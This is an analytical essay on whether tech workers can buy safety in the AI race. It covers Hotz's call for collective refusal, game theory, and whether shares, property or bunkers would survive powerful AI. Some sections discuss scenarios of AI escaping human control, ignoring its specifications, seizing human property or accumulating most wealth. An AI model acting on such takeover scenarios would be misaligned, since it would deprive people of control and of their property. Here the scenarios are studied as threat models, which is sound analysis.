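# Can Anyone Buy Safety in the AI Race? Selling Out, Defection and Collective Refusal

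## The argument and the game theory behind it

The AI race is the competition among a handful of companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable AI systems. One argument against taking part, aimed at the people who staff, finance and profit from those companies, is that the money they make will not keep them safe from what they are building. Each of them still has a private reason to carry on, so they may all end up worse off than if they had stopped. The proposed solution is for enough of them to refuse together. This reasoning comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

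George Hotz, an American programmer, made a blunt version of the argument in a blog post on 17 January 2026 titled "You have three minutes to escape the perpetual underclass". Hotz became known as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, worked briefly at Google, Facebook and Twitter, and founded comma.ai (driver assistance) and tiny corp (AI computing). His title plays on the Silicon Valley slogan "you have 2-3 years to escape the permanent underclass". According to michael-dean-k in *agi-economics*, people who say this mean that these years are the last chance to build wealth before employers replace people with AI agents and robots. The permanent underclass is everyone who misses that chance and stays without wealth or prospects.

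Hotz accepts the forecast but not the advice. He writes for talented people at the technology companies creating this future, which he calls neofeudal because a few owners of machines would stand to everyone else as lords stood to peasants. Labour would have no value. *Tech Workers Contributing to a Future Where Labor is Marginalized*, by mefengl, highlights his line that the best AI costs a billion dollars a month. A billionaire can afford that, but a well-paid engineer cannot. Savings would not protect the engineer, since an AI of that quality could get hold of them through targeted advertising, a scam, or lobbying the government to take them. Hotz therefore asks his readers to consider not participating. Readers quoted his sentence "If you participate, we all lose" in the Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage carries.

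Hotz answered his critics the next day in a second post, "How do I stop participating?", which scorned anyone who hopes to "buy safety for yourself" and told people to do what he had done. Readers in the frontpage thread on that post took him to mean turning down objectionable jobs and building things one would like to see in the world. That asks less of people than leaving technology altogether. Hotz works on AI himself but refuses to work for a certain kind of employer.

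### Three separate claims

The argument bundles together three claims:

- Wealth does not protect: money earned from the race will not shield its owner from the result.
- Joining harms everyone, including the person who joins.
- Enough refusals would prevent the harm.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a rival will finish the same system on the same day whatever anyone at Amazon does. Then taking a job at Amazon harms nobody and a walkout there would prevent nothing, but money may still fail to protect. Or suppose shares in AI companies hold their value. An engineer who owns some stays housed and fed through mass unemployment, so wealth protects her to a degree, but she may still be less free and less secure than if nobody had built the system. Refusal could also work even if joining pays well. If the harm falls only on people outside the industry, a mass walkout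 would spare them, but the engineers would be walking out for other people's sake.

If wealth does protect people, Hotz can appeal only to their conscience, not to their self-interest. If no number of refusals could prevent the harm, refusing does little more than keep a person from taking part in it.

Hotz's readers attacked all three. Some doubted that money would become useless, and others doubted that a resignation matters when someone else will take the job. The reader mmaunder, on frontpage, disputed the harm itself, calling the premise the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed, so machines leave less of it for people. Other readers appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in the work for which it gives up the least other output. mitthrowaway2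 replied that the principle assumes the stronger party cannot expand and take over the resources that sustain the weaker one. Working animals had no such guarantee, and their numbers collapsed in the twentieth century. The reply seems right on this point, since comparative advantage implies that people will have something to sell, but not that the price will cover food and rent.

### Two dangers under one name

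"The harm" can mean two quite different things here, and people often run them together.

One is concentration of power. Kings and factory owners have always needed large numbers of people to work, buy and fight, which gave those people some leverage. An owner of capable robots needs none of them. One reader on frontpage observed that a ruler once had to convince people as well as pay them, but that with drones and automation, capital alone is enough. This worries Hotz, who writes in his second post that the key question about robots is who has root, programmers' term for full administrative control of a machine. He also acknowledges the appeal of the other side. *Questioning the US race for AI dominance*, by mefengl, summarises a further post in which Hotz says that by all accounts he should be a neofeudalist himself, and wonders whether he would feel differently in Elon Musk's position.

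The other danger, loss of control, is that no human will control a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. The catastrophe probability, p, is the chance that such a system, once built, escapes human control with disastrous results for everyone.

Hotz has never put much weight on p. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, Fridman asks him how the human species might end, and he says the most obvious way he can think of is wireheading, with people amusing themselves to death in front of an endless feed. His post "The Doom Justifies the Valuation", published on 21 June 2026, treats predictions of AI doom as propping up the market value of AI companies. A reader in the frontpage thread on that post replied that every Anthropic and OpenAI employee they knew sincerely believed AI might threaten humanity's existence. Both could be right,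 since a sincere belief can also be good for business, and neither point settles how large p is. However, the June post is hard to reconcile with Hotz's own January essay. According to another reader, he is also sceptical of forecasts that AI will wipe out most jobs, and the January scenario starts from that assumption.

The two dangers affect the three claims differently. If power becomes concentrated, the owner of the machines wins and is rich and secure. Wealth therefore does protect people at the very top, and Hotz's warning applies to the engineer with a few million dollars. Joining harms nearly everyone, but not the winner, who has no selfish reason to stop. If humans lose control of the machines, the billionaire fares no better than the engineer.

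OgsyedIE, a reader in the frontpage thread, thought Hotz had shifted from one danger to the other. If an AI is clever enough to take anyone's property, OgsyedIE asked, why would it matter which human has root? OgsyedIE argued that there is nothing between technology strong enough to remove every human advantage and technology that hits a ceiling before it can replace even manual workers. That seems too strict, because an AI could outwit ordinary savers and still obey the company that runs it, which is the case Hotz describes.

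The remedies can also conflict. Someone who fears concentration wants capable AI in many hands, and one of Hotz's defenders named decentralisation as his lasting motive. Someone who fears loss of control sees no benefit in a system having a thousand owners instead of one if none of them can control it. That person may prefer strict rules or a halt, but several readers of the June post suspected that such rules would mainly help the leading companies shut out competitors.

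### The two games

Several readers of the January essay called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. The simplest version has two players who choose at the same moment, with no way to bind each other. To cooperate is to give up a private gain for the group's sake, which here means refusing to take part. To defect is to take the gain at the group's cost, which here means joining, funding or speeding up the race. Each player can end up with one of four payoffs:

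- Temptation (T): I defect while the other cooperates.
- Reward (R): we both cooperate.
- Punishment (P): we both defect.
- Sucker (S): I cooperate while the other defects.

A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which T > R > P > S. The numbers below are only illustrative. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
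| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A in both cases, so game theorists call it A's dominant choice. The same reasoning applies to B, so both defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Talking does not help by itself, because even a player who is certain that the other will cooperate does better by defecting.

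The stag hunt is named after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer together if none of them runs off after a hare. Only the temptation payoff has changed, from 4 to 2.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by cooperating if B will, and by defecting if B will not. Neither choice is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. What keeps the players out of the better one is doubt. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is the better bet when

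q > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)),

which with these numbers comes to one half. At q = 0.6 cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting 1.6. At q = 0.4 the figures are 1.2 and 1.4. A credible assurance can therefore solve a stag hunt, while in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty for defecting, or the players have to meet again and again so that each can answer the other's defection later.

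There are thousands of technology workers, so a version of the game with many players fits them better. Suppose 1,000 people can each take a job in the race. The job is worth 100 to the person who takes it, but each person who joins lowers everyone's payoff, including their own, by 1. Everyone gets 0 if nobody joins, and 100 − 1,000 = −900 if everyone does. Yet each person is always 99 better off joining than refusing, whatever the others do. A lone joiner gets 99 instead of 0, and a lone refuser among 999 joiners gets −999 instead of −900. This is a large-scale prisoner's dilemma, and an example of a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if enough people contribute but each is tempted to leave it to the rest. The example assumes that every joiner adds the same small harm. If a certain number of refusals would stop the project outright, the payoffs would be different.

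The example also exposes a tension in Hotz's case, because the dilemma exists only if the job is worth something. If money will buy nothing, the 100 shrinks towards zero, and once it falls below 1, joining is a mistake even for a perfectly selfish person. Nobody would then need to coordinate. It would be enough to persuade people that the pay is worthless, which much of the January essay seems to attempt. But the pay can be worth having even if its value does not last. As the reader curtisblaine objected on frontpage, a person who stops alone will be "marginalized now instead of later". A few comfortable years outweigh the small harm that one person's work does to that same person, so the dilemma remains even if Hotz is right about the long run.

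Some people would put different payoffs in the table. One reader in the same discussion put his own chance of doom without advanced AI at almost 1, because old age and disease will kill him, and concluded that he might as well take the risk. He prefers a world in which everybody races to one in which everybody stops, so for him P is greater than R, and mutual refusal is no longer an outcome he wants but can't get. Another reader replied that he expected to die before any doom that came without AI, whereas AI raised the danger within his lifetime. The two disagree about what they stand to lose, and they can't use game theory to settle that.

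### Employees, companies and states

People speak of individuals, companies and states defecting in the AI race. An individual defects by taking a job at an AI company or buying its shares. A company defects by pressing ahead with more capable systems when its rivals would have stopped. A state defects by backing its own developers when it could have agreed to limits. (Here a developer is a company or state that builds the most capable AI systems.) *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, by the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Ferguson finds that only money and physical limits constrain them, and he sees little sign of an arms control agreement.

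Cooperation at one level does not guarantee cooperation at the next. If every engineer at one company refused, they would have solved their own collective action problem, but only one company would have dropped out of the race, possibly to its rivals' benefit. A country that halted all its companies would face the same problem with other countries. One of Hotz's critics made this objection in commercial terms, arguing that Amazon has competitors abroad and that if a state holds back its own industry, other states remain free to let theirs grow.

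Players at different levels also differ in their power to change the payoffs. A government can change them for its companies by law, and a company can change them for its staff, but an engineer has no comparable power over either. The demand for a pause is less one-sided than the objection implies. Most people who discuss stopping AI progress want a mutual pause, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, so they are asking a state to stop only if its rival stops too.

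## Whether shares and savings would keep their value

Hotz claims that money from the AI race will not protect the people who earn it, but many of them believe it will. Jasmine Sun (2026) wrote in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* that most people she knows in the AI industry think the median person is "screwed". Many people in San Francisco conclude that they should own some of the machines before the machines take over the work.

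Both sides of this debate assume that AI will do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, which is far from settled. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) describes three views, that AI hollows out jobs, reshapes them gradually or creates new ones, and adds that all three could happen at once. If one of the milder forecasts is right, most people will still have wages to live on and won't need shares to protect them.

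### The case for owning capital

L Rudolf L, who blogs at No Set Gauge, made the best-known case that capital would keep its value in "By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task a person can. Capital here means factories, data centres and software, and the money that buys them. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today, because a rich person who wants a breakthrough has to recognise the rare researcher who could make it and then persuade them to take the job. With AGI, anyone with enough computing power could copy an AI researcher of the same quality. Money would then buy results more easily than ever, while a person's own effort would achieve almost nothing.

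In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that AI would give everyone roughly equal investment advice, so everyone would earn about the same return. Someone with $10 million and someone with $100,000 might both become a hundred times richer, but the first would still have a hundred times as much as the second. The poorer one couldn't catch up by founding a company, because AI would do that too.

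Rudolf did not mean this as career advice, and wrote that he would be sad if readers took jobs in finance because of it. He was more worried about governments. They look after their citizens partly because an educated and fairly free workforce makes a country strong, and AI labour removes that reason. His worry undermines the advice to buy shares, because a state that does not need its workers may have no reason to protect its shareholders either.

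The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published an economic argument, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, in late December 2025. *Capital in the 22nd Century* starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when labour and capital depended on each other.

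As an illustration, suppose 100 machines earn their owners $10 each, for a total of $1,000, and the owners then double the number of machines. If there are too few workers to run the new ones, each machine might earn only $4, for a total of $800, while the shortage of workers raises wages. If the machines run themselves, each might still earn $9, for a total of $1,800. Trammell and Patel think the first case describes most of history and the second describes an automated economy, in which nearly all income goes to whoever owns the robots.

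Starting wealth would then matter a great deal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held their wealth in the same index fund, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75 once all income came from capital. It would probably go higher, because the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorer half own 1%. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

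Unlike Rudolf, they expect the gap to go on widening. Large investors can buy into private companies that small savers can't, and those companies' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If this access helps the rich earn 12% a year while everyone else earns 10%, the ratio between their fortunes doubles in about forty years. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is combining underused workers with imported machines. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* uses the phrase "the permanent periphery" for the fate of countries that build no frontier AI.

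A house is a poor choice for a worried engineer on this account, since a modest home plays no part in making computers or robots. Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that stocks would do better than bonds, which pay a fixed sum. He doubted that AI stocks would beat the rest, because the computing revolution did not enrich IBM and Nvidia's value lies in design work that a superintelligence could replace. He recommended index funds, but these only keep pace with the market. Trammell and Patel tell people who want to get ahead to invest in private AI companies and take unusually large risks, and warn them that "you will probably go bust".

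The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, listed the assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated: that humans survive, remain the main owners of capital, keep control of their own decisions and have their property respected for ever, even at the scale of galaxies. He thought their conclusion followed obviously from these assumptions, but he did not think such a world was plausible.

### Borretti's argument that owners lose too

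In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Fernando Borretti accepts full automation but concludes that owners will lose everything. He pictures the economy of 2036 as a pyramid. AIs and robots form the base and do all the work, and the state sits at the top with its monopoly on violence. A thin layer of shareholders sits between them, some of whom still hold the title of chief executive although AIs run their companies.

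These shareholders have no function. The old aristocracy at least supplied army officers, but machines can both plan and fight wars. The shareholders' uselessness follows from the premise, but it proves less than Borretti needs. Heirs and index-fund investors already do nothing for the companies they own, and the law protects their property under the same rules as a working entrepreneur's. Being useless removes one reason for leaving people's property alone, but it isn't enough to make them lose it.

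Shareholders have only legal titles, which are worth whatever the state will enforce. Borretti argues that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could not resist a seizure, because a government that denies corporations nuclear weapons and fighter jets will deny them autonomous weapons too. He is probably right that OpenAI could not stop a seizure by force. But governments have long been able to seize most companies, and investors in many countries have kept their shares anyway, so something besides force must have protected them.

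The usual explanation for why states leave private property alone is that seizing it makes a country poorer, because people work and invest less if they expect to lose the results. Borretti argues that this would not hold for AI that does what it is told, since it would go straight back to work under a new owner. In his example, a war breaks out and the state demands factories and planes. The owners sue, and the state arrests them and takes their shares. The next day, generals and members of Congress sit on the board of Raytheon, a weapons maker, and the AI that runs the company goes on building missiles.

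Trammell and Patel partly support Borretti. They note that a government would no longer have to let people keep their earnings to encourage hard work, and they imagine a state that owns all capital while AI entrepreneurs compete with one another on its behalf. But they also describe a drawback that Borretti leaves out. Investors who fear a tax or a seizure can build their next factory in another country, and if it needs no skilled workers, they could build it almost anywhere. If an investor with equal holdings in two countries sends all new investment to the friendlier one, that country will hold twice as much of the capital as the other in around a decade at a 5% return, or in a year at a 100% return. A government that seizes shares might therefore lose no output at first but soon fall behind its neighbours. That would deter it less in a war for survival, or if it had no serious rivals,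 so Borretti's argument is stronger for an emergency than for ordinary politics.

He calls the political weakness of the rich the crux of the disagreement and admits that he probably won't convince anyone of it in one post. His evidence is a general appeal to history, in which threatened states have arrested wealthy people and taken their assets. Against this, Zvi quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires did not turn their money into political power. Graham now says that under the current American administration they have tilted elections, paid for pardons and bought news media, although most still do none of this. Both men could be right, because rich people can use their money to keep taxes low for decades and still be unable to stop a government that decides it needs their factories. Graham's examples also concern billionaires, whereas an engineer with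 $3 million in shares has no such influence and would depend on richer owners to defend a rule that covers them both.

Finally, Borretti argues that the officials lose power as well. People sleep and think slowly, so in a conflict a state that lets AI make decisions has an advantage over one that waits for its human leaders. Governments gradually give up control until their leaders only pick from options that AIs present. Borretti considers the objection that democracies have beaten autocracies, but replies that humans ran both, and that a democracy of great apes would still lose to a human autocracy. This is the most speculative step in his argument. It depends on fierce rivalry between states, which they could agree to limit, and it moves quickly from decisions in battle to all decisions. It also fits poorly with the seizure of Raytheon, where the AI obeys whoever owns the company, because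 Borretti later doubts that a superintelligence would be content to serve humans at all. This dispute doesn't matter to shareholders, who would already have lost their shares by this stage.

Owners could also lose their wealth without anyone seizing it. One reader of Trammell and Patel's essay argued that AIs would understand new kinds of capital sooner than people could, so humanity's share of wealth would shrink towards zero through ordinary investing. This assumes AIs can own or at least control property. Zvi thinks the economy would hardly function if they couldn't, and that AIs holding most of the wealth might eventually take the rest while respecting one another's claims.

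### Why property might survive

Simon Lermen, in *On Owning Galaxies* (January 2026), ridiculed the idea that people will trade OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies. Alexander agreed in the comments that nobody gets anything if AI escapes control, but he defended the survival of property as one of several possibilities. He expects AI companies' published specifications, which set out how their models should behave, to keep requiring models to serve users, obey the law and defer to some kind of corporate board, which would later include the government. Anyone who wanted to change the specifications would have to get past the company's safety staff, its shareholders and the state. The new order would grow out of the old one, and money could keep its value because everyone was too busy to abolish it.

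Other readers of *On Owning Galaxies* answered that current models do not reliably follow their specifications, and that a chief executive could fill the key posts with loyal people, as Stalin did. Alexander pointed out that Altman's earlier safety teams had tended to quit and found competitors. The most damaging reply for shareholders concerned *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that Alexander was using as his model. In its happier ending, a small committee controls the AIs. One reader saw this committee as a new ruling class that had replaced the shareholders, as barbarian lords replaced the Roman patricians. Alexander quoted the ending to show that wealth still exists in it, but the same passage puts every tycoon below the few people who control the AIs.

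His argument is fairly persuasive about the first years, when a rushed government has every reason to leave share ownership alone. It is much less reassuring about the following decades, when the shares are supposed to pay off.

### Trading with something stronger

Borretti allows one exception. An economy with a place for human workers might be more productive than one without, because of comparative advantage, which some of Hotz's readers also relied on. If so, people would still matter to the state, and robbing them would again reduce output.

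Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, thinks people lean on this principle too heavily. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, works through a case with two invented countries:

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| **Freedonia** | 6 | 4 |
| **Sylvania** | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make them and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Trade saves each country time, even though Freedonia is faster at making both hot dogs and buns.

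The arithmetic assumes that the Sylvanians survive and keep their land. One of Hotz's readers raised the same objection using working animals, and Yudkowsky explains that a horse's work can be worth less than its hay. Freedonia might likewise gain more by taking Sylvania's fields than by buying its hot dogs. Yudkowsky applies this to a superintelligence that builds a shell around the Sun to collect its light. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would reduce its income by about one part in two billion, the equivalent of $77 from Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he would need a reason to give it away, just as the superintelligence would need a reason to leave the gap.

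Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, is more hopeful. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) models an AI that doesn't care about people and is too strong for them to punish. He argues that it would still take only part of what they produce, just as a secure dictator taxes his subjects instead of taking everything, because people who have lost everything produce less the next year.

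Let G be what the AI gets by grabbing everything at once, M what it gets in each period from a moderate tax, and L what it gets in each later period after a grab. Its patience is δ, the present value of one unit that arrives a period from now, which lies between 0 and 1. Taxing for ever is worth M/(1 − δ). Grabbing is worth G + δL/(1 − δ). The AI therefore prefers to tax when

δ ≥ (G − M) / (G − L).

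In an illustrative case, grabbing yields G = 100 at once and L = 10 in each later period, while taxing yields M = 40 in every period. Taxing is then worth at least as much as grabbing only if δ, the weight given to each period relative to the one before it, is at least two thirds. At a δ of 0.8, taxing is worth 200 and grabbing 140, but at 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and grabbing 110. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be very patient, which corresponds to a high δ.

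In his account, the worst outcome happens only if people cannot punish the AI or switch to a rival, and the AI cares little about the future. Even an AI with a single chance to rob people might hold back, because there is little to steal if they won't produce more than they need to survive unless someone pays them in advance.

The result depends on human output being worth more to the AI than anything else it could do with the same land and energy, which Yudkowsky denies. His objection amounts to a higher L in the formula. If the AI can clear people off the land and get 50 a period by using it directly, the required δ becomes 60/50, or 1.2, and no amount of patience is enough. Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people and suggests that people could pay it to limit the damage it does. The payment would have to be something the AI wanted and could not take.

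In any case, his model would offer an investor little reassurance. It gives the AI a reason to spare people who make things, and his account of restraint even covers slavery, in which a patient owner feeds and educates its workers. But the AI could take the shares of a retired engineer who lives on dividends without losing any output.

### How much the extra wealth would matter

Even if humans keep control and property survives, Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, there is little reason to panic. He thinks that in most futures either everyone dies or there is limitless plenty, and that a few oligarchs own everything only on "a tiny shoreline" between the two. Even then, he thinks, a small amount of charity would make everyone fabulously rich. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander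 jokes that the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies, and that a person who spends the last years of the human era getting rich might end up with a moon 20% bigger.

A reader on Astral Codex Ten objected that everyone's income would then depend entirely on politics and law. Workers today can refuse an offer that is too low, but people who live on a government payment have nothing to withhold, and the government could halve the payment for those with the wrong opinions. This seems a better reason to want shares than the prospect of owning a larger moon, since private wealth gives a person some independence from officials. That independence lasts only while officials respect private wealth, which is the assumption Borretti attacks.

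The same disagreement arose over AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the epilogue, people receive claims on resources in space and may sell them, so those who were already rich can buy other people's galaxies. Everyone is wealthy by today's standards, but their ranking by wealth is permanent.

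One critic replied that the stakes are years of life more than luxuries, because a person needs only so many mansions but might live a thousand times as long with a thousand times the energy. The critic compared the plan to the Russian privatisation of the 1990s, when ordinary people sold their vouchers cheaply and a few buyers took control of the economy. To prevent this, the critic proposed a ban on selling the claims. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's writers said that the epilogue was an attempt to be concrete, and that in practice people should probably hand most of these questions to sufficiently wise AIs.

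The critic also argued that if people believe their wealth when superintelligence arrives will fix their rank for ever, they have every reason to grab what they can before then and to oppose any safety measure that delays the payout. In prisoner's dilemma terms, fear of the permanent underclass makes defecting look more attractive, whether or not the fear is justified.

### Four futures

A made-up example shows how much of a person's fate the shares could decide. It has four futures. The first is catastrophe, with its probability p set at 10%, and the remaining 90% is divided among the other three. In the second, the state seizes private fortunes and former owners live like everybody else. In the third, governments share the proceeds of AI broadly. In the fourth, property and inequality both survive. The probabilities and the scores for how well life goes, from 0 to 100, are all invented.

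| Future | Probability | Life with shares | Life without shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Expropriation | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Broad sharing | 30% | 90 | 90 |
| Property intact, unequal | 40% | 90 | 40 |
| **Average** | | **67** | **47** |

Shares are worth having here because they raise the average by 20 points, all from the last future. Someone who finds Borretti convincing might move 30 percentage points of probability from that future to expropriation, which cuts the benefit to 5 points. Someone who agrees with Alexander about the moons would narrow the gap between 90 and 40. Most of the debate over the permanent underclass concerns these two adjustments, and neither changes the first row. Buying shares doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, and it may help fund the race.

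Suppose everyone's buying and building together raised p from 10% to 37%, and the other three futures became proportionally less likely. A shareholder's average would fall from 67 to about 47, which is what a person without shares averaged when p was 10%. The average for people without shares would fall to about 33, so each of them would still be better off buying.

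## Whether a shelter or a job at an AI company would protect anyone

Shares are worthless in a catastrophe, but some people in technology have prepared for one by buying things like remote land, guns and bunkers. Others hope that working at the company that builds superintelligence first will keep them safe. Some accept the danger because they think AI could cure ageing in time to save them.

### What people have bought and what they have only discussed

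The figure that journalists quote most often is a guess by Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. He told Evan Osnos (2017) of the New Yorker that he thought more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had a hideaway in America or abroad. He added that the decision went along with buying a vacation home, so his figure includes houses that their owners may have wanted anyway. A luxury estate agent quoted in NZEDGE's *Inside the Billionaire Doomsday Business Plan* said that none of the buyers talked about preparing for the end of the world. Many of the rich people Osnos wrote about were less afraid of AI itself than of a public backlash against Silicon Valley as AI took people's jobs.

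Sam Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to (SFist, 2016). His backup plan for a pandemic was to go to New Zealand with the investor Peter Thiel, who has a house there. He and his friends talked about the dangers of an engineered virus, an attack by AI, and a nuclear war over scarce resources. Antibiotics and masks might help in an epidemic, and potassium iodide protects the thyroid gland from one kind of fallout, but nothing on the list seems likely to help against an attack by AI.

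Mark Zuckerberg's shelter in Hawaii is better documented, because *Wired* found it in planning papers. Huxiu's *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026) reports that it covers about 465 square metres, with a passage to the house and an escape hatch, and that the whole estate, including land, cost more than $270 million. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Dupré, 2025) recounts that Zuckerberg called it a "little shelter" and rejected the word "bunker". Thiel bought 193 hectares near Wanaka, New Zealand, in 2015. Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook manager, bought five acres on an island and, according to Quartz, equipped them with generators and thousands of rounds of ammunition.

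Other stories involve only talk of building shelters. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told researchers at a meeting in summer 2023 that the company would build a bunker before it released AGI, and that going inside would be optional. Huxiu describes the bunker as only a proposal. Foundations linked to the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building shelters there, but they never did, according to The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026).

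The newest reports, from autumn 2026, are about Anthropic. Both rely on the *Wall Street Journal*, but their accounts differ. The Korea Daily reports that some employees are scouting remote properties. Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026) reports that discussions of a refuge took place in the company's early days and did not lead to a purchase. Neither report shows that anyone at Anthropic owns a refuge.

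One of the cheapest shelters is a tent supplied with filtered air. An AI safety researcher who goes by the name Henry described his plan for one to Rob Price of Business Insider, whose article appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026). Henry thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will threaten all of humanity within a few years, and he fears a germ that AI has designed or helped to design. He planned to buy a tent made for growing plants, stack professional air filters in front of the intake, and fill the tent with supplies. A fan would push filtered air in, so that air would leak out through any gap and keep germs from drifting in. He expected to pay less than $10,000, including food for three years, though he later decided to build something more permanent on land in California. A company called Fonix sells a ready-made version for $39,000. An ordinary engineer can afford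 that, so what a shelter can withstand matters more here than its price.

### Why a shared loss is different

These refuges work quite differently from insurance, although Osnos and Hoffman discussed them as "apocalypse insurance". An insurer collects a little from many people and pays the few who have bad luck. Suppose 10,000 households each have a 1% chance a year of losing a $300,000 house to fire. About 100 houses will burn down in a typical year, and if the fires are independent, the number will very rarely exceed 130. A $3,900 premium from each household raises $39 million, enough to rebuild 130 houses.

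Now suppose each house still has a 1% chance of burning down, but either all of them burn or none do. In 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing. In the other year it owes $3 billion and has $39 million from that year's premiums, or about 1.3% of the bill. When every house burns, there are no unaffected households whose premiums can cover the others' losses.

Insurers cover floods and earthquakes by spreading the cost across regions or by saving premiums over many years. A worldwide catastrophe leaves no unaffected region to share the cost, and if it is permanent, there are no later years in which to rebuild. Even an insurer with enough money couldn't help if there were no builders left to hire.

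A shelter can protect its owner even in a disaster that hits everyone, because the owner has already bought the food and filters and does not need a solvent insurer or neighbours who were spared. It works only if the disaster ends before the supplies run out and leaves somewhere to live afterwards.

### What a shelter can outlast

The durations below are rough, and any of these dangers could set off another.

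| Danger | How long it might last | What a shelter must supply | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrest | Days to months, or years if the state collapses | Distance, food, protection | Guards or neighbours who turn on the owner |
| Power failure | Days, or months if large equipment needs replacing | Water, heat, fuel, medicine | Fuel or medicine running out |
| Pandemic | Months to years, often in waves | Isolation, clean air, food | Going in already infected, or coming out too early |
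| Nuclear war | Weeks for the worst fallout, years for failed harvests | Thick walls, then years of food | A nearby strike, or a famine that outlasts the stores |
| Loss of control of AI | Possibly for ever | Everything, without outside help | A deliberate search, or the ruin of the world outside |

After a nuclear explosion, the danger from fallout decreases quickly. A common rule of thumb is that the dose rate falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. If the rate is 100 after one hour, it is about 10 after seven hours, 1 after two days and 0.1 after two weeks. A basement with two weeks of water can therefore save many lives. The failed harvests that might follow a nuclear war are a much harder problem, and a remote farm would be more useful against them than a concrete room.

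Money seems to protect people better from unrest than from other dangers, but the rich then need guards. RTÉ's *The ultra rich are spending big to prepare for a major disaster* describes how the writer Douglas Rushkoff accepted an invitation to speak about technology to some very wealthy people and found five men who wanted to discuss doomsday instead. They asked whether Alaska or New Zealand was the better refuge. In Rushkoff's own account, one of them had nearly finished a bunker and asked how he would keep authority over his security force once money was worthless. The men considered locking up the food so that only they could get to it, disciplining the guards with collars, and replacing them with robots, while Rushkoff suggested treating the guards well now.

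A guard normally obeys for wages and for fear of the police, and the emergency removes both. The owner would then have the food, but the guards would have the weapons. Sharing the shelter with the guards' families would give them a reason to protect it, though it would need to be larger and the owner could no longer simply give orders. Robots would solve the problem only for an owner who was sure of controlling them. Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, thinks preparing to escape is a moral miscalculation. In the New Yorker article *Doomsday Prep for the Super Rich* (2017), he argues for investing in solutions instead, and says he usually asks friends who worry about angry crowds how much they have given to their local homeless shelter.

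AI could make several of these dangers worse even while under human control. In September 2026, Bill Gates warned in remarks reported by The Korea Daily that malicious people with the latest AI tools could cause a billion deaths. If they used a virus, Henry's tent might save him, because a virus can't search for people in hiding.

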